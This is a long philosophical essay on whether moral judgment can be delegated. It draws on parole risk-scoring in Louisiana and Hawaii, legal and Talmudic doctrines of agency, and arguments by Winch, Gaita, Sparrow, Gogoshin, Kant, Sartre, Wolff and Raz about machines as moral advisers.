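# Can moral judgment be delegated? The arguments that judging is personal, and what they mean for automated decisions

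## What does it mean to say that moral judgment cannot be delegated?

To say that moral judgment cannot be delegated is to say that certain conclusions, about what is right or what somebody deserves, have to come from the person responsible for them, who may take advice but may not hand the question to anyone or anything else. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have each defended versions of this thesis, and it became a practical matter once courts, insurers and public offices began to use statistical models in decisions about people. Torrecilla Pinero gives a strong version in a 2026 article, which argues that machines may optimise on people's behalf but may not judge in their place, because judgment is personal by its nature. Whether the thesis is true depends a good deal on what "cannot" means.

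### A parole board and a risk score

Parole is the release of a prisoner, under supervision, before the sentence ends. In many US states a board of appointed members decides who gets it, usually after a hearing. Suppose that such a board has a model that scores each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The score could enter the decision in at least four ways:

1. The model informs. Members read the score along with the rest of the file, and then they decide.
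2. The model recommends and a member signs. The score comes with a proposed outcome, which takes effect once a member approves it.
3. The model decides subject to appeal. The outcome follows from the score unless someone contests it and a person changes it.
4. The model decides alone. The outcome follows from the score, and nobody has the power to alter it.

In most American parole practice, risk scores are meant to inform the board's decision. The US National Institute of Corrections advises that risk instruments make predictions about groups, whereas a board must consider the circumstances of the individual before it. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a survey of 35 states, found that most boards consult a score at some point and that departing from it is common. Hawaii comes closer to letting the model decide, subject to the board's correction. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a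 prisoner whom an actuarial tool rates as low risk must be paroled after completing the minimum sentence, unless a listed exception applies or the board has good cause to refuse.

Louisiana has gone furthest. Its tool, TIGER, began to inform parole decisions in 2018. Since 2024, a moderate or high risk score has been enough to bar a prisoner from a parole hearing, ProPublica reported in 2025. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had a clean disciplinary record and a hearing date, but two months before the hearing he learned by letter that he was rated a moderate risk and was no longer eligible. Hawaii's rule works the other way, since a good score there normally leads to release and a bad one leaves the decision to the board. A good score in Louisiana only gets the prisoner a hearing, where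 the panel must vote unanimously to grant parole, as ProPublica noted in a later report.

The formal arrangement does not settle where in this range judging stops. Before 2024, Louisiana's rules left every parole board member free to weigh a prisoner's risk score, yet some members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high one. Another member, the former judge Tony Marabella, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished in prison. A signature does not settle the question either, since a member may sign after reading the file and asking whether the proposal is fair, or may just sign.

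Legislators in Louisiana still made a moral judgment when they adopted the score, because they decided that moderate-risk prisoners as a class should not get a hearing. But they were not considering Alexander, and the people who would have considered him lost their power to decide. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked, "Why have a parole board?" The loss remains even if, as a defender of the law can say, every general rule treats people as a class and nobody complains when a minimum driving age excludes a careful fifteen-year-old.

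### Judging, helping and handing over

Moral judgment is reaching and standing by a conclusion about what is right, wrong, deserved or owed in a case; the phrase covers both the act and its result. This definition leaves open whose conclusion it has to be, since otherwise the thesis that moral judgment cannot be delegated would be true by definition. Writers on machine ethics sometimes use the phrase more loosely, for any output that matters morally, such as a risk score. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks sets that use aside and holds that someone who judges morally can always step back from a goal and ask whether pursuing it would be good. On this account, a system that only pursues the goal has not judged, even if it behaves well. Sparks sees no reason to think a judging machine is impossible, but if one existed, there would still be a question whether its judgment could stand in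 for the board's.

TIGER, by contrast, is an optimised system, meaning a procedure, usually a trained model, built to score as well as possible on a stated target, called its objective. Researchers at Louisiana State University developed the tool. According to the university's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), it draws on 15 years of records of outcomes for more than 100,000 people after release. The university put its accuracy at 80% or better, against 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. A researcher on the project described the versions then in development as logistic regressions. Such a model multiplies each recorded fact about a prisoner, such as age at first arrest, by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.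 The researchers then test it on records held back from the fitting. The calculation does not address how much risk a state should accept so that a sick man of seventy can go home.

Delegation means letting another person or a system settle a question in one's place, so that the answer takes effect without one's own assessment. Assistance means information, argument or advice that a person weighs before settling the question. A case ProPublica found shows the difference. In 2021 Alonzo Allen came before the Louisiana board with the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A prison warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The score assisted the board, which voted unanimously to release him. Three years later the same score settled Alexander's case. Strictly speaking, the board had not delegated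 that question, because the legislature had taken it away from the board and tied the answer to a number.

### Paying a bill and making an apology

Many acts work just as well when someone else performs them. If a friend pays a person's electricity bill, the debt is gone, and it makes no difference to the company who paid. Other acts do not seem to work this way, though for different reasons. One person cannot exercise for another because only the body that moves gets the benefit. A hired mourner can supply tears and a ceremony but cannot do the bereaved person's grieving, because grief is a state of the person who has it.

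Apologising is the closest of these to judging. Tyrone Charles, whom the Louisiana board turned down at the age of 53, used his hearing to apologise to his victim, to the police and to his own family. A lawyer could have drafted the words, and a messenger could have carried them. Had the lawyer composed and sent them without Charles's knowledge, though, the victim would have received a text and no apology from Charles, because an apology expresses the wrongdoer's own acknowledgment of the wrong. (Heads of government do apologise for what their states did, but then the state is the party apologising and the speaker has authority to represent it.)

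Some parts of a parole decision, such as collecting the records and estimating the probability of reoffending, seem like paying a bill, which someone else can do for you. Defenders of the thesis think the conclusion that this man should stay in prison is more like an apology, which you have to make yourself. Their opponents think this resemblance is superficial. They say the important thing is to release the right people and keep the dangerous ones in prison. If another person or a device does this more reliably, they argue, the prisoner and the public have everything they could reasonably want.

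### Four meanings of "cannot"

On the constitutive reading, the result of delegating a moral judgment is not a moral judgment at all, just as an apology sent without the wrongdoer's knowledge is not an apology from him. Philosophers who hold that a moral problem is always a problem for one particular person are arguing for this reading. People often add an argument from Aristotle, that judging takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for when rules do not settle it. This argument may show that an optimised system cannot judge, but it does not rule out delegating to a wise human deputy, who would also have practical wisdom.

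On a more modest reading, judgment can be delegated but responsibility for it cannot. The board that follows a model remains answerable, meaning that others can properly demand its reasons, blame it, or call for remorse. Taken alone, arguments from answerability support only this reading. The main worry about it is that there may be responsibility gaps, cases in which an automated system causes a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. If such gaps exist, responsibility does not always stay with whoever delegated the judgment.

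"Cannot" may also mean that something is possible but morally wrong, as when a parent tells a child that he cannot read his sister's diary because it would wrong her. People who claim a right to a human decision, a right not to have certain matters about them settled by a machine alone, usually mean "cannot" in this sense. They often appeal to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, whatever their merits. Critics of moral deference, the practice of adopting a moral conclusion because a source gives it and without grasping the reasons, make a related objection, but they find fault with the person who defers, who need not wrong anyone else.

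Finally, a rule may make the delegated decision invalid, just as a will is invalid without the required witnesses. Some statutes on automated decisions work this way. Such a rule can exist even if none of the other readings is true, and a legislature can repeal it.

A more accurate model would matter more to some of these readings than to others. It would not affect the constitutive claim, which is not about error. It would weaken a prisoner's complaint that he was misjudged, but perhaps not a complaint that no person considered him.

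### Duties that stay behind

The English law doctrine of non-delegable duties fits the modest reading about responsibility, although its name suggests the constitutive one. A person who hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness. Non-delegable duties are an exception, and the leading case on them is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged negligence by the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, whom a contractor had supplied to the council responsible for the school. The court held that, on the facts she alleged, the council owed her careful performance by whomever it got to do the work, not only care in what it did through its own staff. The duty stays with the defendant even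 though, as Lord Sumption made explicit, the work in such cases may be delegable "and usually is".

The court kept the exception narrow. The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent, as patients and children are and prisoners are likely to be. She must already be in the defendant's custody or care, and have no control over how it meets its obligations. The defendant must have given someone else a function that is integral to its duty to protect her, along with its control over her, and that other party must have been negligent in performing that function. A prisoner's dependence on the state closely fits these conditions. But the doctrine concerns protection from injury, not decisions about release, and its last condition requires a delegate capable of negligence, which a scoring model is not, though the people who built or ran it might be.

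To determine whether a duty survives delegation, we first have to specify what it requires. For example, the UK Supreme Court approved an earlier ruling that an education authority was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority had a duty only to arrange and pay for transport, not to transport the children.

### Agency in the Talmud

The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and legal argument, generally treat a person's agent as the person himself, so a man can divorce his wife or set aside the priests' share of his crop through an agent. But they hold that there is no agency for wrongdoing. Hadran's *Kiddushin 42* gives, with a translation, a passage in which someone sends a fire by another's hand and it does damage. If the carrier is a competent adult, only the carrier is liable. The rabbis reason that when the words of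 the Master (God) conflict with the words of the student (the human sender), one should heed the Master, so the carrier ought to have refused.

Under the English doctrine in *Woodland*, the party who hands over the work stays liable, whereas the rule in Kiddushin stops the person who does the deed from passing responsibility back by saying that someone sent him. In the texts on hired killing collected in Sefaria's *SBHC Summer Kollel*, the rabbis still treat the man who gives the order as liable "according to the laws of Heaven", even where no human court can punish him, though they disagree about how heavy that liability is.

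They also disagree about why the rule holds, and their explanations give "cannot" two different meanings. As Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains, one account is that the sender must have expected the agent to refuse and so never seriously appointed him, which makes the whole agency void. On the other account, the agency is valid, but scripture prevents the guilt from transferring to the sender. If a man sends an agent to betroth a woman forbidden to him, the betrothal is probably void on the first account. On the second it may be valid, with the agent guilty of the offence.

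Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* discusses a case in which the "agent" is a thing, a courtyard where stolen property ends up. Ravina exempts the sender only if the agent is subject to liability, and Rav Samma only if the agent is free to refuse. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. A risk model resembles the courtyard in both respects, which would make whoever put it to use responsible. But the analogy is not secure, because a small child is not subject to liability either, and human courts still exempt someone who sends a child out with fire. The medieval commentators known as the Tosafists explained this conflict by saying that a child falls outside the law of agency altogether. If a model does too, the result is an old version of the responsibility gap, in which the sender is answerable only to Heaven.

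Commandments that a person must perform with his own body come closest to the constitutive claim. The medieval commentary Tosafot Rid, which Sefaria reproduces, discusses why, if an agent is like oneself, a man cannot have a friend wear tefillin (the small leather boxes that hold verses of scripture) for him, or sit for him in a sukkah (the hut in which Jews eat during the autumn festival). The commandment is an obligation on the man's own body, so if the friend sits in the sukkah, the man himself has done nothing. He may have the friend build the hut. In a divorce, by contrast, the husband remains the one who divorces, whoever delivers the document, because the document names him.

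Jewish authorities disagree about which duties a person must perform himself. Dafyomi.co.il's *For Which Mitzvos Does Shelichus Help?* records a long dispute over a father's duty to circumcise his son. The Ketzos ha'Choshen, an influential commentary on the legal code, classes this duty with tefillin, so the father cannot use an agent. Others allow an agent, and one suggestion is that the father's duty is only to arrange the circumcision. The English court made the same point about the taxi firm, and it applies to parole as well. A board whose duty is to see that each prisoner gets a sound decision may obtain one from any reliable source. If the board itself must consider each prisoner, even a perfect model can only help it prepare.

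## Is a moral problem always a problem for one particular person?

Some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that a moral problem, unlike a problem in arithmetic, belongs to the person who has it. If they are right, no outside source, however accurate, could answer a parole board's moral question for the board. This would support the constitutive claim, that a delegated moral judgment is not a judgment at all. The argument starts from a dispute about whether what is right for one person must be right for everyone in the same position.

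### Captain Vere's decision

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, held that anyone who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for every other person whose nature and circumstances are not importantly different. Philosophers call this the universalizability of moral judgments, and most accept it because it rules out special pleading. A man who thinks that he may break a promise but his neighbour may not has to point to some difference between the two cases. The principle also makes delegation look easy, because if the right answer is the same for everyone in a certain position, anybody who knows the position and reasons well can find it.

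Peter Winch, a British philosopher, disputed the principle in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965). His example came from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, a story set on a British warship. John Claggart, the master-at-arms, maliciously accuses the sailor Billy Budd of mutiny in front of Captain Vere. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he strikes Claggart and kills him. Vere thinks Billy is essentially innocent. But the law prescribes death, the country is at war, and Vere fears what will happen if discipline slackens, so Billy is hanged.

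Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and found that he could not have condemned Billy, but he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. Raimond Gaita's *Good and Evil* (2004) reproduces the central passages, in which Winch holds that two people whose situations do not relevantly differ may reach opposite conclusions about what is right for them to do, and that both may be correct. He denied that believing an act is right makes it right. A captain who hanged Billy to protect his own career would have been wrong, however sincerely he believed he was right.

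This is not a contradiction, because Winch thought Vere was finding out something about himself, namely what he can and cannot do, morally speaking. On Winch's account, deciding is part of how Vere finds this out, so he has no answer to find in advance, as someone doing a sum does before deciding what to do with it. His discovery also differs from discovering a fear of heights, because if anyone asked Vere what made it impossible for him to spare Billy, he could only go back over the moral arguments that led him to his decision.

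Many moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's decision, would say that either Winch or Vere must have been mistaken. Cowley (2006), in *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, reports this reaction but thinks nobody has refuted Winch. The two men may also simply have different values, which would make their disagreement an ordinary one. Thomas (1997), in *Values Reasons and Perspectives*, complains that Winch leaves this unclear, and adapts the example so that both people broadly agree on what matters and still judge differently. Gaita thinks this is already true of Winch and Vere, since they would describe Billy's innocence and its importance in the same way. According to Gaita, saying that Winch gave this innocence more weight can only mean that Winch found it impossible to hang Billy and Vere did not. A critic will see this as an admission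 that nothing explains why they judged differently.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built his ethics on universalizability, but his defenders can accept much of what Winch says. Sidgwick's principle mentions a person's nature as well as his circumstances, so Hare's defenders can count the agent's character among the relevant facts. They can then say that anyone like Vere in Vere's position should convict, and that anyone like Winch in that position should refuse. Both judgments are universal because they apply to everyone who fits the description, not to a named person.

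Hare's defenders must still decide how much of a person's character to include in the principle. Cockburn (2026), in *The Interchanges to Which Our Moral Utterances Belong*, raises a version of this difficulty against Winch. If Winch imagines himself in Captain Vere's place but brings none of his own character, he becomes Vere and does what Vere does. If he brings all of it, the imagined captain is no longer much like Vere, and a principle about such captains may fit nobody except Winch. Cockburn argues that drawing the line between a person and his situation already requires moral judgment. So Hare's defenders can keep the principle, but they cannot use it to find out which traits count.

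The enlarged principle nevertheless suggests that Winch has not ruled out delegation. If Vere's character is one of the facts, someone who knew the captain well could take it into account and perhaps work out what Vere ought to do.

Besides, some moral questions, such as whether to torture someone for fun, have the same answer whoever asks them. If a man said that he, unlike Winch, found this morally possible, he would only be telling us something terrible about himself. Gaita accepts that there are such questions. In his example, a would-be thief likes a pullover in a shop, but for anyone who understands what stealing is, that is not even a weak reason to steal it. By contrast, he thinks the loss of a career may have a place in one person's deliberation about an abortion but not in another's.

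At most, then, the right answer to a moral problem depends on who faces it in some cases. But a problem might belong to one person even if its answer is the same for everyone, and Gaita writes mostly about whose problem it is.

### Asking a professor for an answer by Monday

A climber who cannot work out the safest way down a mountain can pass the question to a partner who is better at it, or look it up in a manual, because the question is his only by accident. Now suppose his partner is injured, and he wonders whether he can leave her to fend for herself. He may ask for advice and act on it, but the problem is, in Gaita's phrase, "non-accidentally and inescapably" his.

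Gaita imagines someone who has to make a moral decision by Monday. On Friday evening he tells a professor of ethics that he will have little time over the weekend, and asks for a solution, or at least a range of options, first thing on Monday morning. This would be a sensible request if he needed help with a tax return. Gaita also says that there are no Nobel laureates in morality and no whizz-kids of moral dilemmas.

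Gaita's argument is about the thinking that leads up to a moral decision, not only the decision itself, since nobody can make another person's decision about a mortgage either. He admits to finding it puzzling that someone cannot delegate this thinking and then check the result, as he would check an accountant's review of his tax options. His answer is that we misdescribe the thinking if we treat it as a set of propositions that anyone clever enough could assess. A person with a moral problem is mostly trying to understand what it would mean to do one thing or the other, and nobody can have that understanding on his behalf. Gaita remarks that Martin Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other" would not have been more precise with "one" in place of "I".

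The story of the professor might be absurd only because few people trust professors of ethics to run their lives. De Mesel (2015), in *Do Moral Questions Ask For Answers?*, tries to rule out such explanations by altering the example a step at a time. Jonathan, a cancer researcher, asks a passer-by called Ada whether he should leave his wife or give up his research. She tells him to leave his wife, and he does. In case this is absurd because Ada knows nothing about him, De Mesel has Jonathan send her his diaries, his letters, a biography and his wife's diaries, and lets her reply by e-mail a month later. In case it is absurd because she reasons badly about morality, he makes her a distinguished professor of ethics whose work Jonathan admires. It still seems absurd for Jonathan to read the e-mail and leave his wife.

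De Mesel argues that the difficulty of the question also cannot explain the absurdity, since an investor may reasonably buy shares on an expert economist's word. The question's importance does not explain it either, since a father who must fetch his passport from his hotel and catch a plane to his sick child will follow a stranger's directions without hesitation.

De Mesel thinks Ada lacks a shared history with Jonathan, which is different from information about him, and that Jonathan needs her reasons more than her conclusion. The investor can say he does not care why the economist likes the shares, but if Jonathan said this about his marriage, we would think something was wrong with him. A friend who told him that his research would save many lives, and that his wife might never forgive him, could help him more than one who told him what to do.

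In 2015 De Mesel wrote that even science fiction had no "moral GPS" whose advice it would be reasonable to act on at once. People now ask chatbots about their marriages, but chatbots usually give reasons, so this part of his objection applies less to them than to a bare risk score like Louisiana's. De Mesel also concedes that some moral questions call for a straight answer, and he draws no sharp boundary between moral questions and others. Jonathan is also asking how to live his own life, and it is less clear that someone deciding about a stranger has the same kind of problem.

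### The Dutchwoman's remorse

Gaita finds the same personal character in what people feel after they have acted. He recalls a Dutch woman who appeared in the television series *The World at War*. She had taken in three Jews who were fleeing the Nazis. She was also involved in a plot to assassinate Hitler, and after some days she asked the three to leave because the plot would be at risk if the Nazis found them in her house. Within days they had died in a concentration camp. She said she hated Hitler for many things, but most of all because he had made a murderess of her.

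No court would have convicted her, and Gaita does not think anyone, even a relative of the dead, could seriously have called her a murderess. Still, he takes her remorse to be a lucid response to what she had done. He describes remorse as a pained recognition of what it means to have wronged someone, and a person can owe this response even when nobody is entitled to blame her. Remorse also isolates the person who feels it. Mourners can console one another because they share a loss, but Gaita thinks any consolation the guilty take from knowing that others are guilty too is corrupt.

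If Jonathan leaves his wife on the advice in Ada's e-mail and comes to see this as a terrible wrong, Ada's qualifications will be little comfort to him. By contrast, an investor who loses money on a reputable economist's tip can at least tell himself that he chose sensibly.

This supports the modest reading of the thesis, on which people can hand over a moral decision but remain answerable for it. It gives less support to the constitutive claim, since Jonathan might feel remorse because he let Ada decide, and in that case he did hand the decision over.

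### Standing behind one's words

A scientist who has lost interest in her subject can still speak about it with authority, provided that her memory is good and she has not been bored for too long. But we would not go to a morally jaded person for moral advice. Gaita explains the difference with a story about a man who is deeply bitter over something and asks a friend what he thinks. The friend has thought hard about such matters in the past and believes the man is confused, but he is too weary to engage with him now and just repeats his old conclusions. Gaita thinks the man would be right to be angry, even if he agreed that the conclusions were relevant. The friend may be entirely sincere, but he has nothing to say at this moment. He is not present in what he says or, as Gaita also puts it, does not stand behind his words.

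Moral authority makes a person's moral words deserve our attention, and on this view it comes from the life the person has led and the way they speak from it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that it is better to suffer evil than to do it, but fails to persuade Polus, an admirer of oratory. Gaita asks us to imagine that Polus had instead been convinced by such an argument on a blackboard. Polus would then have shared Socrates' belief but not his understanding. Gaita does not attribute this difference to charisma, which he thinks adds no more weight to a claim than shouting does.

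Gaita can accept the objection that a sound argument is just as sound when written on a blackboard, because his claim is about what Polus would have understood. Whether Polus would be at fault is a separate question for the critics of moral deference.

### Adam, Brian and Charles

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) uses these ideas to argue against the project of building machines that can make moral decisions. He relies heavily on another work by Gaita, the essay "The Personal in Ethics" (1989). From it he takes the point that a moral dilemma is always a dilemma for a particular person, whereas it does not matter who solves a problem in mathematics or engineering, as long as they have the expertise.

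Sparrow compares three men who need help. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured those close to him. He left no instructions, and Adam is his only child. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. If treatment continues, Zack will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and cannot decide, so he consults an app, follows its advice and sleeps well. The app was trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, and it very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give.

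Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage but finds compound interest confusing, so he uses an app that an accountant has recommended. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes will not start, so he does what an engineer at a reliable garage suggests. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, but Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning.

Someone might object that Brian's decision is also his own, since he has to live with the loan. Sparrow answers that a practical decision can have two aspects. If the loan might ruin Brian's family, he faces a moral question about what to risk, and that question is his in the way Adam's is, but anyone may still do the sums. Similarly, anyone may estimate the risk for a parole board, but the verdict is the board's own, as Adam's choice is his.

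Sparrow reaches two conclusions, and a reader can accept one without the other. One is that the decision stays Adam's. Adam may want to believe that the app made it, but if he comes to think it wrong, his remorse will be about what he decided. Sparrow does not fully follow Winch, since he explicitly declines to claim that two people facing Adam's dilemma could decide differently and be equally right. He therefore does not have to dispute Sidgwick's view, but he needs another reason why an app could not supply the right answer.

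Sparrow argues that a machine lacks moral authority because it has not led a life that could show that it understands what is at stake, and it lacks the face, voice and body through which people show whether they are serious or glib. We have no means of telling a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies. A machine can advise Adam only as a book can. It also cannot make moral decisions of its own, because we cannot make sense of the idea that it feels remorse for them. No amount of output would settle whether its remorse was genuine, whereas Sparrow thinks we normally see other people's emotions in their faces rather than infer them. He struggles to imagine that this will ever change, and suspects that if a future machine did come to share our daily lives, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

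### An adviser that knows Adam

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the first of Sparrow's stories. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam and processed his behavior for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and stuck, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Nobody else knew his father as well as he did, so he asks himself who knows him best. Hal offers to help. Adam reflects and then agrees, knowing that there is no perfect answer and that he alone will be responsible for the outcome.

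Adam does seem less foolish in this version, and Gogoshin has filled the gap that Hare's defenders left open by supplying an adviser that knows the facts, even if character is among them. But if Hal only predicts what Adam would choose, Adam has little reason to obey, since he may have chosen badly in the past. Cockburn compares a naval commander with an observer on shore who knows him to be cautious and predicts that there will be no battle tomorrow. The commander may announce the same thing to his officers, but he has decided it. If he had tried to find out what he would do by consulting his own record, he might have been seriously neglecting his duty.

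Hal might instead tell Adam which choice best fits Adam's values, and why. An old friend might do the same, and it is hard to see why such advice should be worthless because it comes from a machine. But Hal would then be helping Adam decide, and Adam would not have delegated the decision. The example is therefore a reason to doubt Sparrow's low opinion of machine advice, but not his conclusion that Adam remains responsible, which Gogoshin accepts.

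Nikolaj Møller, in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), argues against the requirement of moral authority. Readers often judge from a book alone that its author is wise. A fully paralysed army veteran who speaks through a machine can give useful moral advice. A trusted friend may pass on good advice from someone we have never met. Møller also describes Henry, a shy, stammering Christian whose superb judgment on Christian morality is recognised only by his family. Henry does not speak with authority, but people who learn about him have reason to listen. Møller concludes that we should follow whoever judges better, and suggests looking for relevant moral experience and freedom from bias.

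These examples show that a face and an expressive voice are unnecessary, but they don't show that a life is unnecessary too. The veteran's advice is worth having because of what he has been through, Henry has lived by his faith for years, and authors have lives too. The first credential Møller himself names is experience, which he thinks people acquire by acting and seeing what follows. In 2022 he knew of no application whose moral judgment was better than an average adult's. If one had a long and excellent record of moral advice, he would see no reason to hold its lack of a biography against it, but Sparrow would. This is because they disagree about whether anyone could check a record of being right on moral questions without relying on somebody's moral judgment.

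Part of the dispute can be resolved by asking how the advice will be used. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that a person might read the tea towel, think about it, and decide to apply it to her own relationships. Both seem right, because people can think about a moral claim without trusting its source. Authority matters when they take the claim on trust, and the less Adam thinks for himself, the more authority his adviser needs.

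Gogoshin also doubts that a moral agent must be capable of remorse. Perhaps a machine could detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, in some other way. Most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, and a machine might be better than people at following its own advice. This is a reason to expect a machine to behave well, but it could do so without having any moral problems of its own, and Sparrow thinks machines have none.

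### Officials who must decide alike

Adam has to decide about Zack's treatment only because Zack is unconscious and can't decide for himself. Neither Sparrow nor Gogoshin makes much of this. Gaita could say that Adam now has a problem of his own, about what to do for his father, and this seems right. But it means that a question about what should happen to someone can move from one person to another, and that it becomes a moral problem for whoever receives it.

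Parole cases routinely pass from one board member to another. If a member falls ill on the morning of a hearing, a colleague takes the file, and the prisoner has no complaint as long as the colleague is competent. The absent member never had to be the one to decide whether the prisoner should go home. Whoever votes is answerable for the vote and may come to feel remorse about it, but the argument that moral problems are personal does not show that any particular member must decide.

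It would also be intolerable for board members to rely on Winch's conclusion. Suppose two prisoners have the same offence, record and prospects. Tuesday's panel releases one, and Wednesday's panel keeps the other in prison because its members find they cannot do otherwise. If both panels could be correct, the second prisoner would have no grounds for complaint. In Louisiana before 2024, board members treated the risk score so differently that a prisoner's chances could depend on who was on the panel. Few people would defend this by saying that each member had discovered something about himself. Officials exercise the public's power under rules that are supposed to be the same for everyone, so applying Sidgwick's principle is close to being part of their job.

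Vere was an official too. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, denies that Winch's examples show that the universalizability principle is idle. She thinks Vere faces a conflict between a moral duty and a political one, not a moral dilemma. Reid (2019), in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere*, replies to her by building on Winch's work. If Alweiss is right, Vere and Winch could agree entirely about what the law requires of a captain and differ only about whether they could bring themselves to do it.

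That leaves a place for personal conscience, though a smaller one than Winch's argument might suggest. Gaita thinks that when a person says he cannot in conscience do something, we owe him serious regard even if we disagree. A board member who cannot in conscience vote to keep a sick old man in prison should be able to stand aside, but she should not stay on the panel and quietly apply her own standard. While she sits, she has to give reasons that her colleagues could examine and that would hold for the next similar prisoner, and "I could not have done it" is not such a reason.

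None of this shows that a risk model could replace her as a colleague could. If Sparrow is right that machines have no moral problems, then when the board stops asking the question, it falls to the people who designed the model or chose to use it, not to the model. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use one when the stakes are high enough. In Melville's story, the ship's surgeon believes that Vere should lock Billy up and leave the case to the admiral. Vere could have done so, and the admiral would then have had to decide whether to hang Billy. But Vere would still have had to decide whether to refer the case to him.

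## If I act on another's verdict, who has judged?

Several philosophers have built an argument on decisions like Vere's about whether to refer a case to someone else. They hold that people who hand over a moral question remain responsible for the result, and some conclude that these people have not actually delegated the question. Theirs is an argument from autonomy because it starts from the premise that adults direct their own conduct. Unlike Gaita's argument, it does not depend on moral problems being different from problems in arithmetic.

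### A pastor, a priest and a sinking ship

Immanuel Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784, translation in Modern History Sourcebook) is about people who could think for themselves but lack the courage. Kant calls this self-incurred tutelage, meaning that they depend on other people's direction through their own fault. Such a person need not think as long as he can pay, because he has a book that understands for him, a physician who decides his diet and a pastor who "has a conscience" for him.

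Kant complains that it is too easy to let a pastor serve as one's conscience. Laziness and cowardice, he says, keep a great many people in tutelage all their lives, and others readily set themselves up as their guardians. He blames those who remain in tutelage, but they could hardly be at fault if nobody could hand over a conscience. So the essay supports the view that delegating a moral judgment is wrong, but gives little support to the constitutive claim.

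Later in the essay, Kant makes an allowance for officials. He says that an army officer should carry out orders without arguing on duty about whether they are wise, although he may publish his criticisms as a scholar. A clergyman should teach his church's doctrine, but must resign if he finds that it contradicts religion itself. By this standard, a parole board member is not in tutelage just because she follows a rule about risk scores, but she would be if she stopped asking whether she could go on serving under it.

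Sartre (1956), in his postwar lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism*, makes the stronger claim that choosing an adviser is already choosing the advice. During the German occupation of France, a student whose brother had died in the offensive of 1940 came to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his mother lived only for him and might not have survived his leaving. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose. If the student had gone to a priest instead, he would have had to pick between priests who collaborated with the Germans and priests in the resistance, knowing roughly what each kind would say. Sartre adds that even someone who hears a voice must decide for himself whether it is an angel's.

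The example works because the student can predict the answers. Louisiana's legislators could not predict how the risk score would rate Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind prisoner who lost his parole hearing. They decided that the score would settle cases like his, but they did not choose the result in his case, just as two people who agree to toss a coin do not choose heads.

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff turned the argument against the state in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). Because people can choose how to act, he argued, they are responsible for what they do. They can refuse to acknowledge this responsibility but cannot give it up. Taking responsibility means making the final decision about what one ought to do, so an autonomous person may do what he is told, but not because he is told. If the captain of a sinking ship gave orders about the lifeboats, Wolff would probably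 follow them, since disobedience would cause confusion. But he would be acting on his own view of the situation, not on the captain's authority. States claim a right to obedience, and Wolff concluded that hardly any conceivable state could have that right.

Yet Wolff thought that people can hand over their decisions, and that they forfeit their autonomy in this way all the time. A patient who agrees to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes has given up the decision, but in Wolff's view he is still responsible for what he does, since nobody can give up responsibility.

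### When it is reasonable to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied to this kind of argument that people mostly want their own judgment to help them do what they have good reason to do. On his account, a person is normally subject to another's authority if he is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the other's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. He should then let the directive replace his own weighing rather than treat it as one more consideration.

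Simple arithmetic supports following a more reliable judge even when one disagrees, though this may sound servile. Suppose a board member gets 65 cases in 100 right, and an experienced colleague gets 80. If the member follows her colleague's recommendation only when she agrees with it, her decisions don't change and she still gets 65 right. If she always follows it, she gets 80. To do better than that, she would have to recognise her colleague's mistakes. Raz allows for this when a mistake is clear, which is not the same as large. An error of thousands in a long sum may go unnoticed, while a tiny error may be obvious because the answer is a whole number and exactly one of the figures has a decimal. Similarly, without reassessing the case, a member can notice that a recommendation relies on the wrong prisoner's file.

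Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates Raz's view with two farmers who agree that they should divide a common field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They go to an arbitrator, who does the moral reasoning for them and judges what is fair, and they accept that judgment in place of their own conclusions. If the arbitrator had only told them to divide the field fairly, they would have gained nothing by asking.

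In later work Raz made explicit that authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people think the woman should still make the choice herself.

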